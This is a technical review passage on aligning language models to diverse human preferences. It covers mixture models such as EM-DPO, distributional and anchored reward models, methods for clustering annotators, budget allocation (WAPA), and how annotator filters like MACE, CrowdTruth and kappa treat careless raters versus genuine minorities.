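The later version uses Mistral 7B and two larger simulations. In one, 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answer 32 opinion questions according to their country's poll results. For each country, the researchers score whichever fitted model suits it best. EM-DPO averages 73.5% accuracy, against 73.0% for ordinary DPO and 74.0% for separate models trained with the country labels. It beats ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan but does worse for Indonesia and Mexico. With 256 evaluation examples, a single accuracy figure has a standard error of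 nearly 3 points, so these results don't show that grouping improved accuracy.

Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise the reward margins, which are 29% to 39% larger under EM-DPO than under ordinary DPO. A larger margin means the model scores the responses people chose further above the ones they rejected on average, though it needn't rank more pairs correctly. EM-DPO's margins also exceed those of the models trained with country labels. The researchers interpret this as a sign of further groups within countries, but it could also come from differences in how long the models trained.

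The other simulation tests the advantage of offering three options. Each user has one of three personalities and chooses once between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The second personality is the exact opposite of the first, and each of these two makes up 30% of users.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models with known groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
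| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

With two options, accuracy for the opposed personalities is close to chance, as the theory predicts. Adding a third option raises accuracy for both, but their accuracy is still far below that with known groups, and the third personality does slightly worse. A choice among three options also gives more information than a choice between two, so the improvement may not come entirely from identifiability.

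EM-DPO used four groups here, although there were only three personalities. The researchers chose four because reward margins on validation data from each true group levelled off at that number. Accuracy showed no trend as the number of groups changed. An analyst without labels would first have to find a suitably diverse set of validation users. An unnecessary group can also fit noise.

It also makes the fairness results harder to interpret. For the personality test, the paper reports regret for the four inferred groups but not for the three real personalities. The largest regret in that test was 3.44 with the min-max method, 4.14 with ordinary DPO and 6.26 when the system picked one of the four group models at random. In the opinion test, the corresponding figures were 1.73, 3.18 and 3.54.

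### When users are diverse enough

With reliable annotator identifiers, a model can avoid fixed groups and give each person their own weights on a set of shared traits. SharedRep-RLHF does something similar for whole groups. Such a model has to learn the traits as well as the weights, and Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when the users' choices contain enough information to do so. Person i's reward is

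R_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y)

where φ lists the shared traits of a response and λ_i is the person's weights.

Suppose the traits are length and friendliness, and everybody likes both equally. Their choices depend only on the sum of the two, so a model could overstate a reply's length and understate its friendliness by the same amount and still predict every choice. The choices of one person who likes long, unfriendly replies would expose the error.

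Kang's condition is that users' weights must cover every direction in which an error about the traits could change some user's best response. It holds whenever the average of λ_i λ_iᵀ over users has full rank, which requires at least as many users as traits. Kang proves that a simple learner's total error then stays bounded, however long it runs. Kang also proves that without enough diversity in users' weights, any comparable learner's total error grows at least logarithmically.

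The second half of this result seems weaker than it looks. An error about the traits that can't show up in any current user's choices doesn't change any current user's scores, so it can't change their recommendations either. Kang also assumes that everybody's best response leads by a fixed margin, so very small errors don't change recommendations either. Together with the paper's other assumptions, this appears to rule out the case where diversity fails. Diversity matters more clearly for new users. For example, a model of the current users could badly serve a newcomer who likes long replies but dislikes friendly ones.

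In Kang's main simulation, ten diverse users provided 400,000 comparisons over ten traits, or about 40,000 each. Most of the errors came early, in line with the theorem. But users in the filtered PRISM data provided a median of only 22 comparisons, and the simulation did not include an undiverse population as a baseline.

The condition also counts any consistent pattern as diversity. Annotators who click at random have weights of zero and add nothing, but those who simply pick by length help identify the length trait just as people who like long replies do. This isn't necessarily a problem for learning traits, since these annotators do respond to length, but it becomes one when the system treats their weights as real preferences to satisfy.

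### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional reward models need no annotator identifiers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed them as a way to detect hidden context. Instead of one score per response, the model predicts a range of scores that different people might give. A common version uses a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, so that the probability of choosing response 1 over response 2 is

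Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. This model can instead keep the means apart and increase s.

The spread can flag disputed responses. Suppose a response with a mean of 0 is compared with a better one that has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first response loses 99.8% of the time if its standard deviation is also 0.5, but only 69% of the time if its standard deviation is 4. A response that often beats better ones and often loses to worse ones will therefore get a large spread.

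This can happen because some people love the response and others hate it, or because it is so confusing that annotators click at random. The model learns from win rates, which can be identical in the two cases, so s can't distinguish them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise does not interpret a fitted scale as annotation noise, because disagreement may reflect vague tasks or legitimate differences in preference. It also shows that variation in response length can affect the fitted scale even when the strength of people's preferences stays the same.

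In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone can't identify the Gaussian version, so even the size of the spread is uncertain. Adding a constant to every mean r leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every r and every standard deviation s by the same positive number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give the same choice probabilities as means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

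The problem is worse across prompts because people only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ for every prompt without changing any prediction. The model may rank the responses to one prompt by how disputed they are, but we can't tell from comparisons whether one prompt is more disputed than another. When a prompt has only two responses, the data give one win rate from which to estimate two means and two spreads, so the estimates depend on what the network has learned from other prompts.

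### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues propose adding two yes-or-no labels to single responses. One records whether the response's value exceeds a low threshold τ₁, and the other whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. Together they sort responses into bad, normal and good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard bell curve, then

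s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above the lower threshold and 16% put it above the higher one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so the mean r is 0 and the standard deviation s is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on several datasets with split votes. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and PPE-P, a test based on human preferences. The anchored model in the table used labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

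| Training data and test | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

The plain Gaussian model does about as well as Bradley–Terry, which fits the claim that its extra freedom helps little without further constraints. Anchors help a lot on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from learning from DeepSeek's judgements, which the baselines didn't receive.

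What s means also depends on where the anchor labels come from. The proof assumes that the labels vary with the same values that produce people's choices. In the experiments, the labels came from language models or an external reward model, with the cut-offs applied to one score per response. Such labels may fix the scale, but they don't show how much people differ, and part of the resulting spread probably reflects how hard the judge is to predict. Anchor labels from many people would avoid this, though careless ratings would still widen the spread as much as real disagreement does.

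Fang and colleagues use the spread to choose safer responses. Their system scores each response by a low quantile of its predicted distribution, such as r − 1.28s for the tenth percentile, and lower quantiles led to better choices according to a separate reward model. This rule could serve a minority worse, because a response that a few people need and most people dislike has both a low mean and a large spread, and the rule penalises both.

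## Grouping users from a few comparisons each, and choosing whom to ask next

When each person answers only a few questions, chance alone can produce clusters that look like real groups. Researchers have tried to compensate by pooling data across users while sorting them into groups, and by choosing more carefully whose answers to collect.

### Groups that appear by chance

Suppose 1,000 users each make seven comparisons, the median in the filtered Chatbot Arena data, between a short and a long reply. No user prefers either length, so every choice is a coin toss. If an analyst sorts the users into two clusters, one will contain everyone who chose at least four long replies and the other will contain everyone else. The first cluster will have chosen the long reply 66% of the time and the second 34%, but both will choose it 50% of the time on new questions.

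The table shows what happens in the first cluster for this population and two others.

| Population | Long replies among the seven answers | Long replies among new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 66% | 50% |
| Half choose long 60% of the time, half 40% | 67% | 54% |
| Half choose long 90% of the time, half 10% | 90% | 90% |

Seven answers are enough to separate people with strong, opposite tastes. But the first two populations produce almost identical clusters, and only one of them contains real groups. More comparisons reduce this problem slowly. With 22 comparisons per person, the median in the filtered PRISM data, people choosing at random would still split into clusters at 58% and 42%.

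Real users judge different pairs, so one option is to fit a model to each person and cluster the models, but errors in the models then count as differences in taste. These errors can be large. When Chen and colleagues made separate estimates from the two halves of a person's PRISM conversations, the estimates hardly agreed.

### Learning groups and rewards together

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, avoid fitting each person separately. Their method, Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), is meant for products such as powered exoskeletons, where a manufacturer might be able to test three versions for safety but not one for every customer. It has three steps:

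1. Train an encoder, a network that turns each moment of a robot's movement into a list of numbers. It learns from everyone's recordings, without preference labels, by predicting how the robot's state will change next.
2. Freeze the encoder and add a small reward model for each cluster.
3. Alternate between assigning users to reward models and refitting those models, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

The encoder receives no labels, so careless ones can't affect it. The third step adds a "leak" to MaxMin-RLHF's procedure. Each user's labels count fully towards their own cluster and with a weight of 0.05 towards every other cluster. This keeps a cluster with few users from overfitting to their labels.

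Kim and colleagues tested PREC on 30 simulated users and four simulated walking or running robots. Each user labelled 50 short clips individually as good or bad, so the data contained no comparisons. A user's score for a clip was a weighted sum of three features, such as stable posture and steady speed, and the user called the clip good if the score was above 0.5. Users had different weights and labelled different clips.

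Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check the clusters against the true weights. They used the silhouette score, which compares each user's distance from their own cluster with their distance from the nearest other one. It is 1 when clusters are perfectly separate and 0 when users lie on the border between them. These are averages over the four robots:

| Method | Two clusters | Three clusters | Five clusters |
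|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a network to each user, then cluster | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Cluster users by the clips they liked and disliked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Estimate each user's weights on the true features, then cluster | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The third method was given the three features that mattered and PREC was not, but PREC still did better with three or five clusters. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating each user's preferences separately from so few labels. With two clusters, the methods performed nearly equally, and PREC was slightly worse on one robot.

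The result for five clusters needs some caution, partly because some of the simulated populations had only two or three groups. A method that fills all five clusters has to split real groups, which lowers its silhouette score. PREC can leave a cluster empty, which would be useful and would keep its score high, but the published scores don't show whether it did. Other populations were spread out without clear groups, so a good score there means only that PREC put similar users together.

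Kim and colleagues also changed 16% or 28% of the labels, mostly to imitate human lapses such as mistakes or paying more attention to the end of a clip. They measured how well the finished robots suited the users, including the worst-off 30%, and PREC generally did better than both a single shared model and separate models for each user. They report no clustering scores for these noisy labels. The noise also affected all users alike and nobody in the simulation was careless throughout, so the test can't show whether careless users would form a false group.

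They don't report results for small groups either, and the leak could harm those groups. If everyone gives the same number of labels, a cluster with half the users gets about 5% of its training weight from outsiders. A cluster with a tenth of the users gets 31%, and one with a hundredth gets 83%, so its reward model would be trained mostly on other people's labels. The leak did help on average in the experiments. On one robot, removing it lowered the average score of the worst-off 30% from 0.481 to 0.364.

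Pooling also matters less as users answer more questions. On one robot, PREC clearly beat separate models when each user gave 10 to 50 labels, but separate models had the highest average score when each gave 500.

Variational preference learning (VPL), from 2024, gives each user a position in a continuous space instead of assigning them to a group. A network takes the user's answers and produces a bell curve over possible positions, and the reward depends on both the response and the position. A penalty keeps the curve close to a common starting point, so the model treats people with few answers much alike. PAL, from 2025, describes each person as a mixture of a few shared prototypes. Both methods avoid forcing people with intermediate tastes into one group. But a random clicker would probably end up near the middle in VPL or as an even mixture of opposite prototypes in PAL, and so might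 someone with moderate tastes. PREC outperformed VPL in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but those used a simplified VPL adapted to good-or-bad labels, so the original might do better.

### Two groups of people who judged summaries

In real data, nobody knows the true groups. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried clustering on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a small language model to predict the workers' choices, along with an embedding for each worker, a list of numbers meant to capture that worker's taste. They sorted 21 workers into two groups by their embeddings and trained a reward model for each group.

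The pooled model's win rate, the share of held-out choices it predicted correctly, was 52.1%, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the two group models. The researchers conclude that the group models fit each group better, but they describe the work as preliminary, and the evidence for real groups is weak.

All three models are barely better than guessing. The paper gives no error bars or repeated runs, and with 6,000 held-out comparisons in a group, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. It also doesn't report the pooled model's score on each group separately, so one group may just be easier to predict. The paper doesn't say whether the held-out choices were kept out of the data used to sort the workers.

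The worker embeddings could be mostly noise. With eight numbers per worker, Shashidhar and colleagues pointed out five pairs of workers with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 or at most −0.75. Random embeddings would produce about four such pairs among the 210 possible. With sixteen numbers per worker, the highest similarity they pointed out was 0.45, and random embeddings would produce about seven pairs at least that similar. They did not name any pair at both sizes.

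This dataset would allow much stricter checks, because the 40 workers who appear in both its training and test parts made 78,500 comparisons in the training part alone, an average of nearly 2,000 each.

### What would show that a group is real

It is reasonable to require at least that two users who share a cluster on one run usually share one when the algorithm restarts from different values. But stable clusters may not reflect real differences between users. In the example of 1,000 users who choose at random, sorting them by the same seven answers would produce the same two clusters every time.

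A better check is to sort users by half of their comparisons, sort them again by the other half, and count how many are grouped with the same people both times. If users chose at random, the two groupings would agree only as often as chance predicts. The check should compare individual assignments and not just an average over all users, because the average can be very stable even when each person's answers are too few to place them in a group. *LLMAdBench (2026)*, a test of how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human data into random halves and found reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966, but those figures are for aggregate preferences.

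The group models should also predict new answers from their own members better than the pooled model does for the same people. They should also beat models trained on random groups of the same sizes, since any split changes what a model learns. For Reddit TL;DR, this second test would mean dividing the 21 workers at random many times and checking whether gains of about a point are unusual among those splits.

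Even then, accuracy is not very sensitive to wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of a reward model's training pairs, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Accuracy might likewise barely change if a tenth of a cluster's labels came from people who didn't belong there. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank more clearly, but to use that gap, an analyst would need a model trained on clean labels for comparison.

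A lasting careless habit, such as always picking the longer reply, would still pass all these checks.

### Asking the same question again

Repeating questions tests whether the members of a suspected group answer consistently. Reversing the order of the responses the second time also reveals people who choose by position. The table gives the chance that each kind of annotator picks the same response twice, if the two answers are independent.

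| Annotator | Same order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Has a taste and picks the favourite 90% of the time | 82% | 82% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the response on the left | 100% | 0% |
| Picks the longer response, with 10% misclicks | 82% | 82% |

Testing a whole group for random clicking takes fewer repeats per person than testing one individual. When ten people each answer five questions twice, we would expect about 41 of the 50 pairs of answers to match if everyone picks their favourite 90% of the time, and about 25 if everyone clicks at random. A mixed group is harder to recognise. If half its members pick their favourite 90% of the time and half click at random, 66% of the pairs match, the same rate as in a group where everyone picks their favourite 78% of the time. Telling these two groups apart requires enough repeats per person to compare individuals.

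Real people may be less consistent than the 90% assumed here. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)*, participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, with one answer drawing on personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

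We would expect a match rate of 68% from people who pick their favourite 80% of the time. At that level, distinguishing someone who has a preference from someone who clicks at random, at odds of 20 to 1, takes about 16 comparisons, twice as many as in the constructed dataset. The sample is small, though, so the standard error of the 68% is at least 5 points.

Annotators were more consistent in *PARIKSHA (2024)*, a study of language model answers in several languages. It repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order of the responses swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. The difference from 68% could come from clearer differences between the responses or from a shorter gap between the two judgements. A high average also doesn't rule out a few annotators who choose by position. If 5% did so and the rest were 95% consistent, the average would still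 be about 90%.

It is hard to tell why one position wins more often unless some comparisons are repeated with the responses swapped. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people may remember the last response they read more vividly. If stronger models are the reason, annotators should still prefer the same responses after a swap, rather than whichever response comes second.

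Removing people who fail a consistency test can also remove an opinion they share. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. The less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They treat this as evidence that unstable judgements distort the result. But someone who rated every prompt 100 would look perfectly consistent, so consistency may partly reflect a habit of giving extreme ratings.

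Asking people to explain their choices is a less reliable test than it seems. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot responses and then justify their choice. On 200 occasions, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. A person can therefore give a convincing reason for a preference they never expressed. Unprompted requests, such as PRISM participants asking for shorter answers, are probably better evidence because the people making them were not asked to defend a choice.

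Repeats also don't show whether people in a cluster share a taste, since ten people with ten different tastes could each answer consistently. To check this, the analyst needs new questions on which the cluster is supposed to differ from everyone else.

### Whose answers to collect

Each repeat or new question uses part of a limited budget. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), a method for dividing such a budget between people. It assumes that a language model has already guessed everyone's choices from written profiles, and that the guesses are better for some people than for others. WAPA then selects which guesses to replace with real answers.

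A person's utility U is 1 minus the average squared error of their labels, and a real answer counts as having no error. Since the true errors are unknown, WAPA estimates them with three larger language models. If the first model gives response A a probability p and the larger models give it an average probability μ, the expected error is

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the first model says 90% and the others average 30%, s is 0.57. If they all say 90%, it is 0.09. WAPA therefore tends to ask about comparisons where the larger models contradict the first one. The value of asking is roughly proportional to

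s × w × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

The weight w gives priority to people in a target group the developer has chosen. When ρ is below 1, the last factor gives extra priority to people whose labels are currently poor. In one of the main tests, ε was 0.5, ρ was −5 and target members had double weight. A person with a utility of 0.77 then counted about 1.6 times as much as one with 0.87. WAPA picks the most valuable question, updates that person's utility, and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this maximizes the estimated objective, though the estimates may be wrong.

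WAPA doesn't discover groups. It needs a profile for every person, and a developer who wants to favour a group has to name its members in advance. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that when group membership is known, even one comparison per user can be enough to guarantee each group a certain level of welfare.

The main experiments used simulated people with synthetic preferences, and the target group was a random tenth of them. WAPA could replace 20% of the guesses. These are the average utilities for one collection of simulated people from Africa, multiplied by 100:

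| Source of real answers | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random choice | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, average utility only | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, priority for the target group and the poorly served | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

WAPA helped the worst-served tenth even when it gave nobody priority, because it chose questions that the first model was likely to get wrong. Adding priority mostly helped the target group. By itself, the extra weight for poorly served people raised the utility of the worst-served tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four main collections.

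The priorities mattered even less after training. Ding and colleagues trained language models on the completed datasets and measured how well the models predicted new choices. With the priorities in the table's last row, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of correct labels would have brought. But varying the priorities, which they did on two collections, changed each measure by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data. Choosing informative questions clearly helped, but there is little evidence that choosing whom to favour also helped.

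With real annotators, WAPA's error estimate could also direct questions to the wrong people. The formula for s is equivalent to

s = (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The first term is an error that better information could correct, and the second is the person's own unpredictability. Suppose the estimates are accurate. For someone who clicks at random, and whom the first model correctly gives a 50% chance of choosing either response, s is 0.25. For someone who chooses A 90% of the time, but whom the model gives a 60% chance of choosing A, s is 0.18. WAPA would ask the random clicker first and record their random choice as a perfect label. Using only the first term would reverse the order, because the random clicker would score 0 and the other person 0.09.

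The larger models would rarely recognise a clicker at present, because they predict choices from profiles, not past answers. The risk would grow if developers added past answers to improve the estimates.

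## Removing careless annotators from two opinion datasets

Few preference datasets repeat questions, so developers usually can't check whether an annotator answers consistently. Many instead try to filter out careless annotators by removing those who seldom agree with the others. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024), for example, keeps only workers whose average agreement with the others is above a threshold.

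*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tests filters of this kind on two datasets in which earlier researchers had already marked some people as careless. Although the data are safety ratings and survey answers rather than comparisons of two responses, they allow a direct test of whether a filter removes careless people or people with unusual opinions.

### Who counted as careless

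The safety ratings come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor et al., 2023). In its DICES-350 part, 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each person answered 16 questions about each conversation, and the answers combine into an overall rating of safe, unsafe or unsure. Aroyo and colleagues marked 19 people (15%) as low-quality raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating.

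The survey of 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about their work comes from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023). Two of the researchers checked the compulsory written answers for spam, such as text copied from the question, identical text in several responses, or nonsense. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of the survey's numerical questions, such as how much workers like bonus payments, and counted 40 of the 207 workers (19%) as careless.

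These marks are useful because they draw on evidence that the filters don't use, but they can be wrong. Someone who pastes nonsense into a text box may still give honest numerical answers. Huang, Fleisig and Klein originally dropped 59 responses, not 40, for spam or incompleteness. The other 19 were presumably incomplete, in which case the test counts them as genuine. In DICES-350, annotators could be marked for giving the same rating every time, so the marked group was bound to include people with fixed answers. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work.

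Removing the raters marked as careless from DICES-350 excluded 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. The men may have been less careful, but the removal also changed whose opinions the dataset records.

### Four ways to measure distance from the consensus

Many methods for combining the answers of unreliable annotators build on *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate how often doctors make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the right answer. Their model gives each annotator a table of error rates, the probabilities of each answer given the true one. Expectation–maximisation then alternates between estimating the true answers from the error rates and the error rates from the true answers.

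Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Three annotators label one item:

| Annotator | Answer | Probability of that answer if the truth is 1 | Probability of that answer if the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

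Multiplying the entries in each column together and by the category's share gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for category 2. The item therefore has only an 11% chance of belonging to category 1, although two of the three annotators chose that category.

The Dawid–Skene model ignores annotators whose answers don't depend on the truth, which is right for random clickers. It also uses the answers of people who are reliably wrong, by reversing them. Passonneau and Carpenter saw no such people in their own data on word meanings, but a preference minority can produce the same pattern of answers. In the constructed dataset where every item is divisive, minority members choose against the majority's favourite 90% of the time. If the display order is shuffled, the model treats each of those choices as nine-to-one evidence that the majority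 is right.

Fleisig and colleagues tested three filters, each of which scores annotators and removes those with the lowest scores.

- MACE, from Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, reduces the error table to a probability θ of giving the true answer, called competence, and a personal pattern for when the annotator isn't trying. The filter uses θ as the score.
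- CrowdTruth multiplies a person's agreement with other individuals by their agreement with the combined answer. It gives more weight to agreement with people who have high scores themselves, and less to ambiguous items.
- Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) for a pair of annotators. The filter averages it over everyone else.

*CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) aims to allow for legitimate disagreement by not blaming annotators for ambiguous items. In an example from *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021), one worker who contradicts 19 others loses a lot of quality score, while workers who split evenly lose less. This helps when opinion is evenly divided, but annotators in a small minority are in the same position as the one worker against 19.

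The constructed dataset shows how each score treats a minority. The table assumes a shuffled display order. The CrowdTruth scores are from CrowdTruth's first pass, before it weights people and items.

| Annotator | Divisive items | MACE competence | CrowdTruth | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | All | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Minority | All | 0 | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| Random clicker | All | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
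| Majority | One fifth | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Minority | One fifth | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Random clicker | One fifth | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

When a fifth of the items are divisive, all three filters (CrowdTruth, kappa and MACE) remove the careless annotators first. When every item is divisive, CrowdTruth and kappa remove the whole minority first, and MACE does not distinguish the minority from the careless annotators. Kappa switches to removing the minority first when about 56% of items are divisive.

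This is close to the 59% at which mean loss starts to rank the minority above the clickers, because the filters and the upweighting methods measure nearly the same thing. The filters remove the people who fit the consensus worst, while upweighting gives those people more influence. Neither approach can be right in every dataset unless the model allows each group its own consensus, as the NUTMEG model does.

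### How many of the marked annotators the filters found

Fleisig and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of annotators that a filter classifies correctly as careless or genuine. Because most annotators are genuine, removing nobody is already 84.6% accurate on DICES-350 and 80.7% on the survey. Removing an annotator marked as careless raises accuracy by as much as removing an unmarked one lowers it, so a filter beats removing nobody only if more than half of the annotators it removes are marked as careless.

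On the survey, no filter beat removing nobody. At every threshold, at least half of the people removed were unmarked. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, while CrowdTruth quickly fell below that baseline. Accuracy was highest when the filters removed only the two to five lowest-scoring annotators out of 123 (2% to 4%). Even if all five were marked, 14 of the 19 marked annotators would remain.

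Accuracy is a demanding measure because it treats losing a genuine person as being as bad as keeping a careless one. On the survey, random removal would pick a marked person 19% of the time, so a filter would still be informative if 40% of the people it removed were marked, even though it would score below the baseline. Whether such a filter is worth using depends on how much harm a careless person does compared with losing a genuine one.

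In the survey, two workers who disagree about bonus payments can both be describing their own feelings correctly. Agreement with the consensus therefore shows only how common a worker's feelings are, which helps explain the results.

Fleisig and colleagues checked how the filters affected the recorded opinions by comparing each item's average label after filtering with the average among all the unmarked annotators. On the survey, the gap between these averages changed little until the three filters had removed about 5% of people, and then it grew. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth widened the gap much faster than the other methods. All the methods eventually moved the averages away from those of the genuine annotators, so Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of people.

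Some of this drift is unavoidable, since any average becomes less exact when fewer people contribute to it. But all three filters, CrowdTruth most of all, also generally made the remaining answers more alike, which random removal did not. The filters were therefore removing people partly because their answers were unusual. Fleisig and colleagues measured how alike the answers were with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer to an item and highest when the answers are evenly spread.

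Filtering annotators by their agreement with the crowd can penalise experts on safety ratings. Aroyo and colleagues also had trust and safety experts label the DICES-350 conversations, and the experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of all the conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". If the experts called about half of the conversations unsafe, somebody who answered "safe" every time without reading would match the crowd on about 76% of them, compared with 66% for the experts. The filter would then rate that person as more reliable than the experts.

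### Fixed answers and random ones

Careless annotators in both datasets were less random than the filters assume. Fleisig and colleagues plotted the entropy of each annotator's answers against their MACE and CrowdTruth scores. Most annotators marked as careless fell well within the range of the unmarked ones. Those who stood out, most clearly in DICES-350, had unusually low entropy because they gave nearly the same answer throughout. MACE caught many of these low-entropy annotators, but CrowdTruth caught only some.

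This pattern arises partly because Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who always gave the same rating when marking careless annotators. We therefore can't use the marks to estimate how often careless people in general give fixed answers. The marks are better evidence that many careless people are hard to detect, because people marked for working too fast could have given any pattern of answers and mostly gave ordinary ones. Some of them may have been genuine annotators who read quickly. Entropy and a single score are also crude summaries, so examining which items each person got wrong might separate more of the careless annotators from the rest.

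Fleisig and colleagues then tested the filters on two kinds of simulated careless annotators. One kind answered at random, and the other always gave the dataset's most common answer.

| Simulated behaviour | DICES-350 | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | All three filters beat removing nobody, and kappa did best | All three filters beat removing nobody |
| Always the most common answer | MACE found every one, and the others did worse than removing nobody | All three did worse than removing nobody |

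When the simulated spammers answered at random, accuracy peaked at the point where the number of people removed equalled the number of spammers, as it should. CrowdTruth failed when the spammers always gave the same answer, because someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with many other people. Just over 60% of the overall ratings in DICES-350 are "safe", so someone who always says "safe" agrees with other ratings that often, while someone who picks at random from the three options agrees only a third of the time.

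MACE found the fixed annotators in DICES-350 because it can model an annotator as always giving the same answer. But on the survey, most questions had the same most common answer, which MACE treated as the true answer. It therefore rated the people who always gave that answer as perfectly competent, and everyone who expressed their own opinion as less competent.

Kappa's failure is more surprising. An annotator who always gives the same answer agrees with any varied annotator as often as chance predicts, so the pair's kappa is zero. In DICES-350, that should put fixed annotators below most genuine ones, if genuine annotators agree more often than chance predicts. But for two annotators who always say "safe", chance agreement is 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the result may depend partly on how the software handled these pairs.

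### What random clicking leaves out

Tests that simulate carelessness only as random errors probably make a method look more reliable than it is. For example, Zhai and colleagues tested their outlier-resistant training with flipped labels, and the careless annotators in the main constructed dataset click at random.

Replacing those ten clickers with people who give fixed answers shows how much the assumption matters. The table covers the case where every item is divisive, in which ranking by loss put the minority above the clickers. It gives the mean loss and the excess loss (the loss beyond that of a person's own best model) for the careless annotators and the minority.

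| What the ten careless annotators choose | Their share of the B labels | Mean loss, careless / minority | Excess loss, careless / minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B at random | 23% | 0.88 / 1.39 | 0.19 / 1.06 |
| Always A | 0% | 0.19 / 1.61 | 0.19 / 1.29 |
| Always B | 37% | 1.31 / 1.21 | 1.31 / 0.88 |

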